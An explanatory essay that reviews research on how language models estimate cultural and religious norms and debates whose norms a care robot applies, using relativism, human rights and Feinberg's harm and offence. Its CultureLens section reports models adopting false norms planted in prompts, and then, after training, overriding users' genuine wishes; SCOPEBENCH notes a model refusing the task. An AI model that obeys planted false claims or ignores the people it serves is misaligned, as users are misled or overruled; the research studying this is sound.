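GSEN's participants had answered in local languages, but the models had been prompted in English, so the researchers put 30 of the scenarios to the models in the languages of 16 societies. This raised the correlations across societies by 0.04 to 0.12 and restored between 22 and 69 per cent of the missing variation. To check whether the variation between countries matched the survey's, the researchers also asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Using each country's own language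 brought the models closer to the survey for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but not for GPT-5 or Claude, and both improvements were small enough to be due to chance.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful test because their participants answered the same Arabic questionnaire. For each point of difference between the two societies in the survey, the models' estimates differed by −0.02 to 0.10 points in English and −0.19 to 0.06 points in Arabic. A negative figure means the model tended to reverse the difference. None of the models reproduced the difference in either language, so a robot that spoke Arabic to an Algerian resident could still apply norms that were no more Algerian than Saudi.

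Leaving the society out of the prompt does not help either, because the models then default to their own version of American norms. Real Americans' survey ratings ranked only between 4th and 24th out of 90 in closeness to these default ratings.

Describing a group more precisely may do little to improve a model's estimates of its norms. GSEN's participants were mostly students, so Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 to estimate the ratings of university students instead of people in general. Its estimates changed noticeably, but their average correlation with the students' ratings was only 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the estimates about people in general. A model may likewise answer differently when asked about "elderly Hindus in Leicester" instead of "people in England", but the difference alone wouldn't show that it knows anything about elderly Hindus in Leicester.

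The models were also poor at estimating how norms have changed. For 26 societies, the researchers asked them to estimate the ratings of 120 behaviours today and twenty years ago, then compared the estimated changes with those measured between the older survey by Gelfand and her colleagues and GSEN. Guessing that every behaviour had become more acceptable would have been correct in 56 per cent of cases. Gemini was correct in 65 per cent, but the other three models scored between 46 and 52 per cent. Most of these models therefore could not safely update a twenty-year-old entry in the robot's store.

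### Would they do better with blasphemy?

The models were much more accurate about some behaviours than others. GPT-5's average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues found that the models were more accurate about behaviours that people describe as vulgar, even after allowing for how much societies differ over them. There was no such link for behaviours that people find inconsiderate or senseless.

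Their tentative explanation is that people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, so models have more to learn from. If so, blasphemy should be a promising case, because newspapers report blasphemy trials and religious authorities publish rulings. Vulgarity is also connected with purity, one of the moral foundations that GSEN measured, and purity matters to many people who object to religious insult.

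But the evidence for this explanation is weak, because people often called only three of the 15 behaviours vulgar: kissing, flirting and swearing. Vulgarity made up about half of the moral complaints about these three, but no more than a fifth for any of the other twelve. The link held when the researchers removed any single behaviour, but kissing and flirting both concern romance, so models may simply know more about courtship customs than about other norms.

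The text about blasphemy may also be misleading. A model could learn from news reports that the Akal Takht prohibits AI films about the Sikh gurus and still be unable to estimate how many Sikhs would object to a particular film. Reporters are also more likely to cover a religious joke that caused a riot than the many that believers laughed at. The GSEN comparison shows only which countries are stricter, but how people judge "God must be asleep" depends on who says it and why. Eriksson and colleagues did not test religious offence, so the advantage for vulgar acts is a reason to run such a test, but not to trust a model's judgement of blasphemy now.

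### Stating the norm in the prompt

A designer can rely less on the model's knowledge by including the relevant norm in the prompt. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models use such information. It turned etiquette norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource, into 2,633 short situations from 75 countries. In one, Sarah eats with her left hand. The prompt gave the model either the rule against doing so, or the country (India) and a general value such as hygiene in dining, or only the country. The model had to decide whether her behaviour was acceptable, unacceptable or neither.

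Even when given the rule, the best models answered fewer than 82 per cent of the questions correctly. Two graduate students scored 95.6 per cent on a sample of the same task. When given only the country and a general value, the models scored below 60 per cent. They were also worse at recognising unacceptable behaviour than acceptable behaviour, which is a problem for a robot that is supposed to avoid giving offence. These models are more than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

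*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the norm in the prompt is wrong. It introduces CultureLens, a set of 9,261 scenarios based on Cultural Atlas entries for 75 countries. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. According to the Atlas, people there do not open gifts immediately. The researchers had another model write a contradictory norm for each scenario, in this case that people do open gifts immediately.

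Arif and colleagues asked three fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B, for advice. Two other models then judged whether the advice matched the Atlas. The table gives the percentage of matching answers.

| Information in the prompt | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country nor norm | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| True norm, no country | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
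| Country and true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

Stating a true norm in the prompt worked very well, so a carer's accurate note could make up for much that a model doesn't know. But stating a false norm made the advice worse than giving no cultural information. For example, when the prompt named only Sweden, Llama correctly wrote that a guest may politely decline a second helping. When the prompt also contained the false norm, Llama stated as fact that declining was impolite there.

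When the models were told only the country and had to choose between two ready-made answers, they chose the documented one between 75.6 and 87.3 per cent of the time. Their own advice matched the documented answer less often, so multiple-choice tests may overstate how well a talking robot would do.

Naming the country made a stated norm more persuasive, whether or not it was true. For example, people in Samoa often point with their chins. When the prompt stated this norm without naming Samoa, Gemma called it a trick question and replied that people typically point with their fingers. When the prompt named Samoa, Gemma accepted the norm. Naming a country also made Llama and Gemma more likely to follow a false norm, but made no clear difference to Qwen. If the models were checking the norm against what they had learned about the country, naming it should have made them less likely to follow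 a false one.

The Atlas describes customs by country and may be wrong about a particular region or generation, so "true" in these results means only that the Atlas lists the norm. All the prompts were in English. Larger models may reject false norms more often. The main results also don't separate religious norms from the rest.

### Knowledge that the prompt overrides

A model may follow a false norm because it never learned the true one, or because the prompt outweighs what it learned. Arif and colleagues tested this on 400 scenarios per model. They let Llama and Gemma process the whole prompt but blocked the connections through which the false norm could influence the answer. The block raised the share of Llama's answers that matched the Atlas from 18 to 58 per cent, almost the same share as when the prompt contained no norm. Gemma's share rose from 14 to 66.5 per cent.

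The improvement came mostly in scenarios that the models had answered correctly from the country's name alone. In those, blocking the norm restored the right answer in 89 per cent of cases for Llama and 86 per cent for Gemma, which indicates that the prompt had overridden knowledge still present in the models.

The researchers also trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, on the models' internal activity just before the first word of each answer, to predict whether the model would reject the false norm. Given one scenario in which the model rejected the norm and one in which it did not, the probe rated rejection as more likely in the first about 79 per cent of the time for Llama, 84 per cent for Gemma and 92 per cent for Qwen. So how a model would treat the norm was largely determined before it produced a word. The probe does not show what determined this, because a classifier can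 use signs of an outcome that do not cause it.

The way a prompt presented a false norm had a large effect on how often the models' answers matched the Atlas. When the prompt attributed the norm to "a guide to local customs", no more than 7.5 per cent of any model's answers matched. When the prompt presented it as hearsay, 30.5 per cent of Llama's answers matched, 45 per cent of Gemma's and 86 per cent of Qwen's. When the prompt included a sentence in which the user doubted the norm, these figures rose to 43.2, 59.5 and 91 per cent.

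A robot that looks up norms and adds them to its model's prompt might include an outdated entry under the heading "Guide to Indian customs", the kind of label that makes a model least likely to question it. The designer could instead include the evidence and date from the record, for example that the norm comes from one expert's note in 2019 and that nobody has confirmed it. But Arif and colleagues tested these variations only on false norms. Expressing doubt might also make a model ignore true ones, and a designer would have to test for that before adding a warning to every entry.

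### Training a model to object

Arif and colleagues trained the models on good answers to prompts that named only a country. The models then gave better advice on such prompts, but when a prompt included a false norm, they followed it even more often than before. For countries that had appeared in the training, the share of answers that matched the Atlas despite a false norm fell from 17.3 to 5.7 per cent for Llama and from 40.8 to 15.3 per cent for Qwen.

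The researchers then added examples in which the right response was to correct a false norm. This raised the shares to between 85 and 93 per cent, even for eight countries they had kept out of the training, so the models had apparently learned a general way of handling dubious norms. But they also became a little worse at using true norms, and their share of matching answers was 5 to 7 percentage points lower than that of the untrained models.

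More troublingly, the training made the models less likely to recommend following a person's wishes when these departed from local custom. A further test used scenarios with such requests, such as a host who asks a guest to keep their shoes on. The considerate response is to do as the host asks. The original Llama model recommended this in 74.9 per cent of its answers, but only 25.6 per cent after the training. Gemma fell from 83.7 to 36 per cent and Qwen from 84.1 to 21 per cent. A care robot with such a model might be told that Mr Patel likes visitors to use his first name, and still call him "Uncle" because that is how people address older men in India.

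Following the prompt may not always have been a mistake, either. When asked about authority in an Egyptian household, Qwen described the usual custom, then wrote that "your prompt explicitly overrides this general cultural norm" and followed the prompt. A family can have its own rules, and a bare sentence about what people do doesn't make clear whether the user is wrong about the country or is describing a particular household. A carer could avoid the ambiguity by writing "Mr Patel has asked us to use his first name" instead of "People here use first names."

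Adding genuine requests to Llama's training removed most of the side effect. The model then recommended doing what the person had asked in all 500 test cases, and still gave the documented answer in about 82 per cent of cases when the prompt stated a country and a false norm. However, its resistance to false norms fell from 80.4 to 66.6 per cent when the prompt named no country. Every request in the test was genuine, so the results don't show how the model would respond if a visitor falsely told it that Mrs Khan had asked to see the film.

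## Are there standards a machine should apply everywhere?

Suppose a language model could predict every community's norms perfectly, and someone asked it, "Was my cousin's remark blasphemous, and should he be punished?" The model might predict that most of the cousin's neighbours would say yes to both. Its designers would still have to decide whether it should endorse that answer. Their decision depends partly on whether any standards apply to everyone, whatever their community believes.

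### Relativism and universalism

Moral relativists hold that an act is right or wrong only relative to some moral framework, such as a society's, and that no framework is the single correct one. The philosopher Gilbert Harman compared this to motion. A passenger sitting in a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the ground, and there is no further fact about whether she is really moving. On this view, the cousin's remark could be wrong relative to his home village's morality and acceptable relative to that of the city where he now lives.

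In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Harman made a narrower claim about the word "ought". When we say that someone morally ought not to do something, we assume that he shares an understanding with us that gives him a reason not to do it. Harman thought we could call a killer raised to respect only fellow members of his criminal organisation an enemy, but that we would misuse language if we said he morally ought not to kill. If the cousin has left the religion, his relatives could likewise call his remark vile, but on Harman's view they could not properly say that he ought to have kept a rule he no longer accepts.

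In *Natural Moralities* (2006), David Wong accepts that there is more than one true morality but denies that every code qualifies. A morality has to help people cooperate and live worthwhile lives, and human nature limits which codes can do that. He also rules out codes that people would accept only because they believed falsehoods, such as one that keeps a caste obedient with false stories about its members' abilities.

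Universalists hold that some moral standards apply to everyone, including people who reject them. The same standard can still be met in different ways in different places, so a robot that shows everyone respect might call one woman "Auntie" and another "Dorothy". Because these standards don't depend on how many people accept them, a universalist can say that slavery was wrong even when much of the world accepted it.

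Universalists don't have to be liberals either. A human-rights lawyer may believe that no state should punish anyone for insulting God, while a devout believer may think that nobody anywhere should insult God. Both are universalists, so an engineer who gives a robot "universal standards" still has to choose which ones.

### Does disagreement support relativism?

A common argument for relativism starts from the fact that communities disagree:

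1. Communities disagree deeply about whether mocking God is wrong.
2. If there were one correct answer, they would not disagree so deeply.
3. So there is no one correct answer, and whether mocking God is wrong depends on the community.

The second step is false as it stands. People once disagreed deeply about whether the earth moves, and one side was mistaken. The relativist needs a stronger premise, that the disagreement would continue even if everyone had the same information, reasoned well and had plenty of time. Nobody can test this, and blasphemy is a poor example because the two sides often disagree about more than morality. Two villagers may both think it wrong to endanger their neighbours, while only one believes that God will punish the whole village for an insult. Still, further information seems unlikely to settle what God does, so their disagreement could last indefinitely.

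The conclusion also goes too far, because if no answer is uniquely correct, every answer may be mistaken. In *Ethics* (1977), J. L. Mackie used moral disagreement to argue that there are no objective values, and that ordinary moral claims are false because they assume there are. Lasting disagreement counts somewhat against universalism, but it doesn't favor either Harman's view or Mackie's over the other.

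Broad agreement like that in the GSEN survey doesn't prove a standard correct either, because people in nearly every society can share a mistake.

### Does relativism support tolerance?

Many people find relativism attractive because they dislike seeing one culture impose its standards on another. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Right and wrong depend on each society's own morality.
2. So no society's morality is more correct than another's.
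3. So nobody should interfere with another society's practices.

The last step is a moral claim. If it holds only for societies that value tolerance, then a society whose morality requires punishing foreign blasphemers does nothing wrong by its own standards when it punishes them. If it holds for everyone, at least one moral standard is universal, which contradicts the first step. Bernard Williams made this objection in *Morality* (1972).

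Wong avoids the problem by adding a separate moral premise, that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were reasonable and well informed. Relativism then removes one justification, that the other side is simply wrong about morality. But the case for tolerance depends mostly on the added premise, and a relativist who rejects it can be thoroughly intolerant. The premise also protects individuals within a society. Villagers who want to imprison the cousin would have to justify this to him, as well as to foreigners who object.

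A robot's designer faces the same difficulty. The rule "Always follow the norms of the local community" would itself apply everywhere, so the designer has to justify it just as much as a rule against torture. It would also make the robot help enforce whatever the community enforces.

### Thin morality and human rights

Michael Walzer accepts that morality varies a great deal but thinks people can recognise some standards across cultures. He opens *Thick and Thin* (1994) with television pictures of marchers in Prague in 1989, carrying signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". He understood at once what they wanted and would gladly have joined them, although he might have disagreed with many of them about how to run a health service. Walzer calls the morality he shared with the marchers "thin", and each society's full system of duties, virtues and customs "thick". An objection to torture is thin,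 while "blasphemy" is a thick concept because nobody can apply it without knowing what a particular community holds sacred.

Walzer thought that people learn their own culture's thick morality first and only later discover the thin part that it shares with other cultures. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, take from him the point that people cannot easily tell which parts of their morality outsiders share, because they feel breaches of shared and unshared rules just as strongly. An engineer could not find the thin part by asking members of one community which of their rules mattered most to them.

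Human-rights documents are attempts to write down minimum standards for everyone. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 with no votes against and eight abstentions. The Declaration forbids torture and cruel punishment, and protects freedom of religion and expression. Saudi Arabia abstained and objected to the right to change one's religion.

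Such a text has the advantage of being public, so users can see which standard a machine's designers have chosen and argue about it. But it isn't always clear how to apply it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted a fine for insulting Muhammad, whereas the UN Human Rights Committee rejects blasphemy laws almost entirely. Both would oppose beating or executing the cousin. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids torture and, in countries that still have the death penalty, restricts executions to "the most serious crimes", which the Committee takes to mean intentional killing. Human rights standards therefore clearly rule out the worst punishments, but they are less clear about a fine and don't settle whether the cousin should have made the remark.

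Some critics regard human rights as one culture's thick morality presented as universal. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) that people who try to encode neutral principles always bring in assumptions from their own tradition. That is a good reason to check the principles with people from other traditions, but it doesn't show that a ban on torture is unjustified, since a standard can be sound wherever it came from. The people who appeal to human rights are also often members of the community whose norms are in dispute, such as dissenters or converts.

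### Harm and offence

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg separated two complaints that people may have about the cousin. For Feinberg, harming someone means wrongly setting back their interests, for example in health, property or liberty, while offending them means wrongly causing an unpleasant state of mind, such as disgust, shame or anger. In *Offense to Others* (1985), he accepted that the law may sometimes restrict offensive conduct, but only after weighing how serious the offence is against how reasonable the conduct is.

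Offence is more serious when it is intense, lasting and widespread, and when people cannot easily avoid it. It counts for little if they chose to risk it. The offending conduct is more reasonable if it matters to the person doing it or has social value, and less reasonable if that person acted out of spite or could easily have done it elsewhere. Feinberg gave special weight to the expression of opinion.

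By this test, the man who smirked "God must be asleep" at Mrs Khan while she prayed has little defence, because he acted out of spite and she could not avoid hearing him. The comedy in the lounge is a closer case, because it matters to the resident who asked for it, but he could watch it in his room. Feinberg's test supports the dissenting judges in the Innsbruck film case, since nobody had to watch the film.

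Feinberg realised that this account only partly explains what upsets a devout person. Mrs Khan objects mainly to the insult to God, rather than to the distress it causes her. Feinberg called this "profound offence" and took it seriously. But he thought that people who are offended merely by knowing that something happens out of their sight could not claim to be its victims, so protecting them from offence was not a good enough reason to punish it.

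A dispute over blasphemy can still involve harm. Someone who tells a crowd to attack believers threatens their safety, and a crowd that attacks the cousin harms him. In Pabna, the mob that blamed a boy for a Facebook page did far more harm than the page did.

A believer may reject Feinberg's division altogether if she thinks that blasphemy wrongs God, or that it harms the whole community by bringing divine punishment. Feinberg counts only setbacks to people's interests as harm, and a court would need public evidence of them. A state or a care home that serves several religions has a good reason to do the same, because otherwise each religion would be entitled to demand protection from harms that the others think imaginary. A believer could accept this to live peacefully with her neighbours, while still thinking that it leaves out what matters most.

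### Why a correct prediction doesn't justify a verdict

On 14 October 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, released their system Delphi with a paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), and a public website. Users could type in a situation and receive a verdict such as "It's bad". Its answers made it unclear whether Delphi was predicting a moral judgement or making one. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), people began posting them on social media almost immediately.

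Delphi learned from a large collection of short descriptions of situations, each paired with a judgement. Many of them came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Most of the crowdworkers behind the source datasets were white and lived in the United States. In effect, Delphi estimated p(j | s), the probability that people like these would give judgement j about situation s.

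Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, reply that even a perfect estimate would reveal only what a poll of the same people would. They compare such estimates with a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that did not depend on anyone's guess, and they argue that a moral question has no such answer to check against. In parts of Europe, most people hold hostile views of Roma. A model trained on judgements from those places could accurately predict that people there would approve of discrimination against Roma.

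If most people in a place approve of excluding Roma children from the school, we can conclude that excluding them is right only by assuming that whatever most people there approve of is right. Few people would accept this assumption if they saw it stated. It would mean that every reformer was wrong until most people agreed with her.

Delphi's wording didn't show whether it was reporting a norm or endorsing it. When a user entered "Drinking coffee if you're Mormon", it answered "you shouldn't". This is a reasonable report of a church's rule, but it omits whose rule it is. Delphi also called drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is medical advice rather than a moral judgement. Because its verdicts recombined the answers of many crowdworkers, users had nobody to argue with about them.

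Talat and colleagues conclude that a model cannot produce moral judgements without creating and reinforcing norms. This is true of an answer like "you shouldn't", but not necessarily of "most of these crowdworkers would say you shouldn't". Some users will treat a prediction as advice however it is worded, and Delphi's website warned that its outputs should not be used for advice. Naming the people whose judgement the system predicts would at least let a user ask why those people's opinion should matter.

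Jiang, Hwang and colleagues on the Delphi team gave a later answer in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They point out that millions of people already rely on chatbots and similar systems to help them make decisions. They present Delphi more narrowly, as a system that predicts the moral judgements of participants in the United States, and acknowledge its biases and limited awareness of other cultures. They also suggest combining learned judgements with explicit principles, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls.

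The Delphi team is right that the subject can't be avoided, because a chatbot that advises people about their families will make moral assumptions whether or not anyone studies them. But by describing Delphi more narrowly, the team concedes much of what Talat and colleagues had argued, and someone still has to choose the principles. In 2021 the team had already checked Delphi's answers against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which makes sense only if the Declaration can be used to show that the crowd is wrong.

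Since Delphi, researchers have continued to treat agreement with people as moral competence. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers, published between 2020 and 2025, that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements in carefully chosen scenarios. Training can also favour agreement with people. Developers commonly adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, and *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) warns that this can amplify the majority's views and average away disagreement.

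### Living together without agreeing

Leibo and his colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think that designers should stop looking for a single standard. In their 2024 paper, a behaviour is normative when a community has an established pattern of approving of it or disapproving of its opposite. Appropriate behaviour therefore depends on the setting. Swearing is acceptable from a comedy-writing assistant, for example, but not from a kindergarten teacher's assistant. An assistant that had to suit every setting would be bland everywhere, so the researchers prefer many assistants that different communities can adapt.

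Leibo and colleagues extended this argument in 2025 by challenging what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that people with enough information, time and freedom from bias would eventually agree on one set of values. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) relies on this assumption. It would have an AI pursue what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ...". Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They replace convergence with the assumption that disagreement will last, and ask how people can live together anyway. They answer that courts, legislatures, customs and habits of compromise keep conflicts under control.

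They recommend that AI systems have detailed information about their surroundings, that communities shape the norms of the systems they use, that these norms keep changing in response to feedback, and that users, developers, platforms and regulators share authority over the norms.

Much of this advice is sound even if the axiom is true. The residents of the lounge might agree about the comedy after a thousand years of ideal discussion, but the robot has to decide now. Leibo and colleagues are less convincing when they extend the argument to facts. They largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion because standards of evidence, in their view, are also cultural. But whether the boy in Pabna had any link to the Facebook page did not depend on his accusers' standards of evidence, and he needed someone to insist on that. Leibo and colleagues do allow that better information can resolve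 some disagreements.

Leibo and colleagues' approach has more trouble with local norms that persecute a minority or a dissenter. Suppose a religious community adapts its home robots to notice which members have stopped praying and report them to the elders. The robots are well informed about their surroundings, the community has shaped their norms, and the elders' feedback keeps them up to date. Leibo and colleagues say communities must respect "broader societal constraints", and spreading authority among several bodies might let a regulator intervene. But if the wider society also punishes people who leave the religion, neither safeguard would do much to protect the members who have stopped praying.

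In their 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues recognise that appropriate behaviour can be morally terrible, and give slavery as an example. In 2025 they call their view pragmatism, not relativism, and accept condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes as principles that some political systems defend to protect pluralism. Their main concern is to prevent conflict from tearing a society apart, and they want the losers of each decision to remain engaged in society. But a minority that is too frightened to complain causes very little conflict, and a lone dissenter could hardly destabilise a country, so the framework gives a stronger reason to placate a large, angry group than to protect one unpopular person.

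*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) proposes a "moral threshold" to deal with such cases. Several conflicting courses of action can be acceptable, but the threshold excludes unreasonable ones. The paper criticises relativism for providing no criteria for rejecting oppressive norms. A threshold would provide them, though someone has to decide where to set it. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) likewise argues that some decisions, such as the wording of a shared safety policy, cannot preserve every disagreement, so people need a legitimate way to make those decisions. Leibo and colleagues also leave room for standards that apply everywhere, since they expect the company that supplies the underlying model to maintain "fundamental safety guardrails".

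### Can models tell local norms from universal ones?

A model that is supposed to respect both local customs and universal protections has to distinguish between them. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SCOPEBENCH* with 3,323 norms. They labelled 975 of them universal, drawing on human-rights treaties, medical ethics, values frameworks and AI safety datasets. The other 2,348 were each specific to one of 49 countries and came from existing collections and a survey of local people.

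The scope of a norm is the set of people it is meant to bind. Scope inflation means treating a local norm as binding on everyone, such as telling a Norwegian that she must never stand her chopsticks upright in rice. Scope deflation means treating a universal protection as merely local, such as describing the ban on torture as a European custom. In the simplest task, in which a model labels each norm "universal" or "specific", the two error rates are:

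- inflation rate = specific norms that the model labels universal ÷ all specific norms
- deflation rate = universal norms that the model labels specific ÷ all universal norms

GPT-4.1 had the highest deflation rate of the 21 models. It labelled about 680 of the 975 universal norms (70 per cent) as specific, but only about 80 of the 2,348 specific norms as universal. Other ways of asking produced very different results, as the table shows.

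| Task | Deflation, lowest to highest model | Inflation, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Label the norm universal or specific | 0.2–70.0% | 1.1–7.6% |
| Choose from four countries, "universal" or "none" | 1.2–22.1% | 1.7–12.9% |
| Say yes or no to each country separately | 0.0–1.8% | 3.0–33.0% |

In a final task, GPT-5.5 wrote 5,671 statements that each contained a mistake about scope or named the wrong country. The models had to say whether each statement was accurate and explain why. GPT-5.5 then graded their replies, counting a reply as "harmful" if it accepted the mistake or gave further incorrect guidance. The share of harmful replies ranged from 29 per cent for o3-mini to 51 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, excluding Claude Haiku 4.5, which often refused the task. Models accepted universal norms presented as local far more often than local norms presented as universal.

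Models that were good at labelling norms did no better in this final task. Six of them labelled at least 97 per cent of the norms correctly, yet 40 to 42 per cent of their replies counted as harmful. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two results was only 0.09. So a robot's designer could not rely on a labelling test to predict how a model would handle a mistaken claim in conversation.

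The individual figures are harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues define a universal norm as one that binds everyone, but their instructions to the models for the labelling task defined it as one that "applies broadly across most human societies". A norm can meet the first definition without meeting the second. Many societies do not respect the right to change one's religion, for example, so a model that called it "specific" might be following the instructions correctly. Some of the 70 per cent may therefore reflect how widely societies observe a norm rather than whether it binds everyone.

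The 33 per cent figure has a similar problem. The yes-or-no task counted a model as inflating a norm if it linked the norm to any country other than the one it came from. If an entry about taking off one's shoes indoors came from Japan and the model also answered yes for South Korea, that would count as inflation, even though the answer would be correct and wouldn't imply that the custom binds everyone.

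The same model wrote the statements and graded the replies, which could bias the results. Liang and colleagues checked the grading against people's judgements of 200 replies and found 87 per cent agreement. They also had two models from other companies regrade 10,500 replies. The ranking hardly changed, and no model's share of harmful replies moved by more than 5.8 percentage points. But these checks cannot catch faulty statements, because the graders had been told that every statement contained an error. If GPT-5.5 wrote a true statement, such as "In Norway, parents are expected to feed their children", a model that called it accurate would be right, but the graders would have been told that the statement was wrong. "Harmful" is also a strong word for a reply that agrees with a statement placing a dining custom in the wrong country.

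The selection of norms matters more for blasphemy. Three reviewers checked the proposed label for each of 4,345 candidate norms, and Liang and colleagues dropped the 1,022 whose label fewer than two reviewers accepted. The difficult cases in a sample of the dropped norms included hospitality, respect for family and religious dietary customs, where a widely shared value takes a local form. Leaving them out makes the scoring clearer, but a robot in a care home will meet such cases at mealtimes.

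All 211 norms in the religious category have the label "specific". Under the benchmark, a believer who thinks that nobody should insult God therefore commits scope inflation. That standard is reasonable for a machine that serves people of many religions, but it is a moral position rather than an empirical finding. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels involve a normative commitment that some traditions contest.

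### The cousin's remark

A model can treat the first of the user's two questions about the cousin largely as a prediction. It would need to know what the cousin said, to whom and in what spirit, and which community the user has in mind. It could then answer, for example, "Many people at your mosque would probably consider this an insult to the Prophet, though some might take it as a clumsy joke." This answer attributes the judgement to the people who would make it and allows that they might disagree.

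No prediction can answer the second question. A relativist who goes only by the village's morality would have to call the punishment right relative to the village if the village approves of it. Harman might add that the villagers can't say the cousin ought to have obeyed a rule he doesn't accept, though they could still treat him as an enemy. Wong would ask whether they could justify the punishment to him. The human-rights lawyer would say no, and so would Feinberg if the remark had merely offended people. For Walzer, the community's thick morality determines whether the remark was blasphemous, but a beating would violate thin morality. A universalist who believes that God's law requires punishment would disagree with all of them.

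Leibo and colleagues would say that a suitable reply depends on where the question came up, and would expect a model's supplier to set some limits. Anyone who sets a limit against recommending violence has to defend it as a standard for every community, including those whose members would vote against it.

Much also depends on what the user means by "punished". If the family wants to know whether to report the cousin to the police in a country where blasphemy carries a death sentence, a model that went along with local opinion could help get him killed. If his grandmother wants him to apologise before he comes to dinner again, none of these philosophers would have to object, and the model could help him write the apology.

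## Whose norms should a robot in a home or care home apply?

A rule against recommending violence holds in every home, but it doesn't settle what a robot should call Mrs Chakrabarti or whether it should play music while she prays. On such matters the robot has to follow somebody's standard. The person it serves could claim the right to set that standard, and so could the householder, the family, the staff of a care home, the local community, the state through its laws, and the company that made the robot.

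### Who has a claim to decide?

The person the robot serves has the most obvious claim to set its norms, because she has to live with the result. The ethicists Tom Sorell and Heather Draper proposed six values for robots that keep older people company at home: autonomy, safety, enablement, independence, privacy and social connectedness. They ranked autonomy highest. Zhong and Schmiedel report in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) that older people and carers in international focus groups accepted this ranking, except where safety was at risk.

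A resident's authority over how the robot treats her doesn't extend to how it treats other people. The man who wants the comedy may decide what the robot calls him, but not whether it tells Mrs Khan that her prayers are nonsense. In a lounge the robot serves everyone present, so the rule "follow the person served" can give a dozen different answers.

In a private home the householder usually sets the rules for guests, and he may have paid for the robot. That is a fair reason to let him decide how loud it may be at night or which rooms it may enter, but not to let him decide everything. The person who pays is often the most powerful member of the household, and a robot that always took his side would leave his elderly mother or teenage daughter with less power than before. In a care home it isn't clear who the householder is, because a company may own the building but a resident's room is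 her home.

Relatives know things that nobody else does, such as that a father has never eaten beef, and they can speak for him when he no longer can. They may also be more or less devout than he is, or embarrassed by him. The researchers who tested the CARESSES robots in care homes sensibly let residents choose who would be involved. According to *The CARESSES study protocol*, each resident nominated up to three relatives or friends to take part as informal carers and said which was the main one. Families still had considerable power. Three of the residents invited did not join the trial because their families refused consent, even though the screening was meant to exclude anyone with more than mild cognitive impairment.

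Staff have a claim to set the norms because they are responsible for residents' safety and are present day and night. An institution can also apply one rule to everyone, so that the loudest resident doesn't always win. But a norm such as "lunch is at twelve" may exist for the kitchen's convenience. Staff also disagree with each other. Zhong and Schmiedel describe an experiment in which caregivers and medical staff considered a robot that films an older person in the bathroom to detect falls. The medical staff worried about the person's dignity and wanted to respect a request to stop filming. The caregivers thought that watching was part of their duty, even if it infringed the person's autonomy. The researchers then designed software that analyses the movement of the person's joints and doesn't store the pictures, which made the disagreement less important but didn't settle it.

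Bertram Malle proposes that a robot should learn the norms of its community. This works well for noise that the neighbours can hear, but less well for private behaviour indoors. For a care home in Leicester, "the community" could mean the city, the street or the residents, and a resident has no duty to follow the city's tastes in her own bedroom.

An advantage of using the law is that anyone can look it up and it applies whoever owns the robot. It also covers some cultural matters. Regulations from 2014 require care providers in England to meet residents' reasonable food requirements, whether these come from preference or from religious or cultural background. But the law doesn't cover forms of address or most films, and this regulation doesn't specify which meal to serve when a resident's preference conflicts with his religious background. In a country with a blasphemy law, a robot that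 took all its standards from the law might censor a man alone in his room.

Only the manufacturer can decide what the robot does when a carer first switches it on, before anyone has told it anything. But the manufacturer has never met the residents. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) calls relationships with AI systems "layered" because a provider is also involved. The provider can decide which languages the system speaks, whether its manner is friendly or formal, and when to switch it off.

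They compare this with parents who hire a nanny. Parents who have to let the nanny go will normally try to prepare the child, because they care about the child for its own sake. Nothing in the arrangement gives a provider that kind of concern for the user, though it has a commercial interest in keeping her engaged. When the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, updated its system, the chatbot stopped returning users' sexual advances, and people found that someone else had changed the norms of what had felt like their own relationship. In a care home, the home chooses the product, and the resident may never deal with the company. If her robot has said grace with her every day for a year, an update could stop it overnight, and she would have nobody obvious to complain to.

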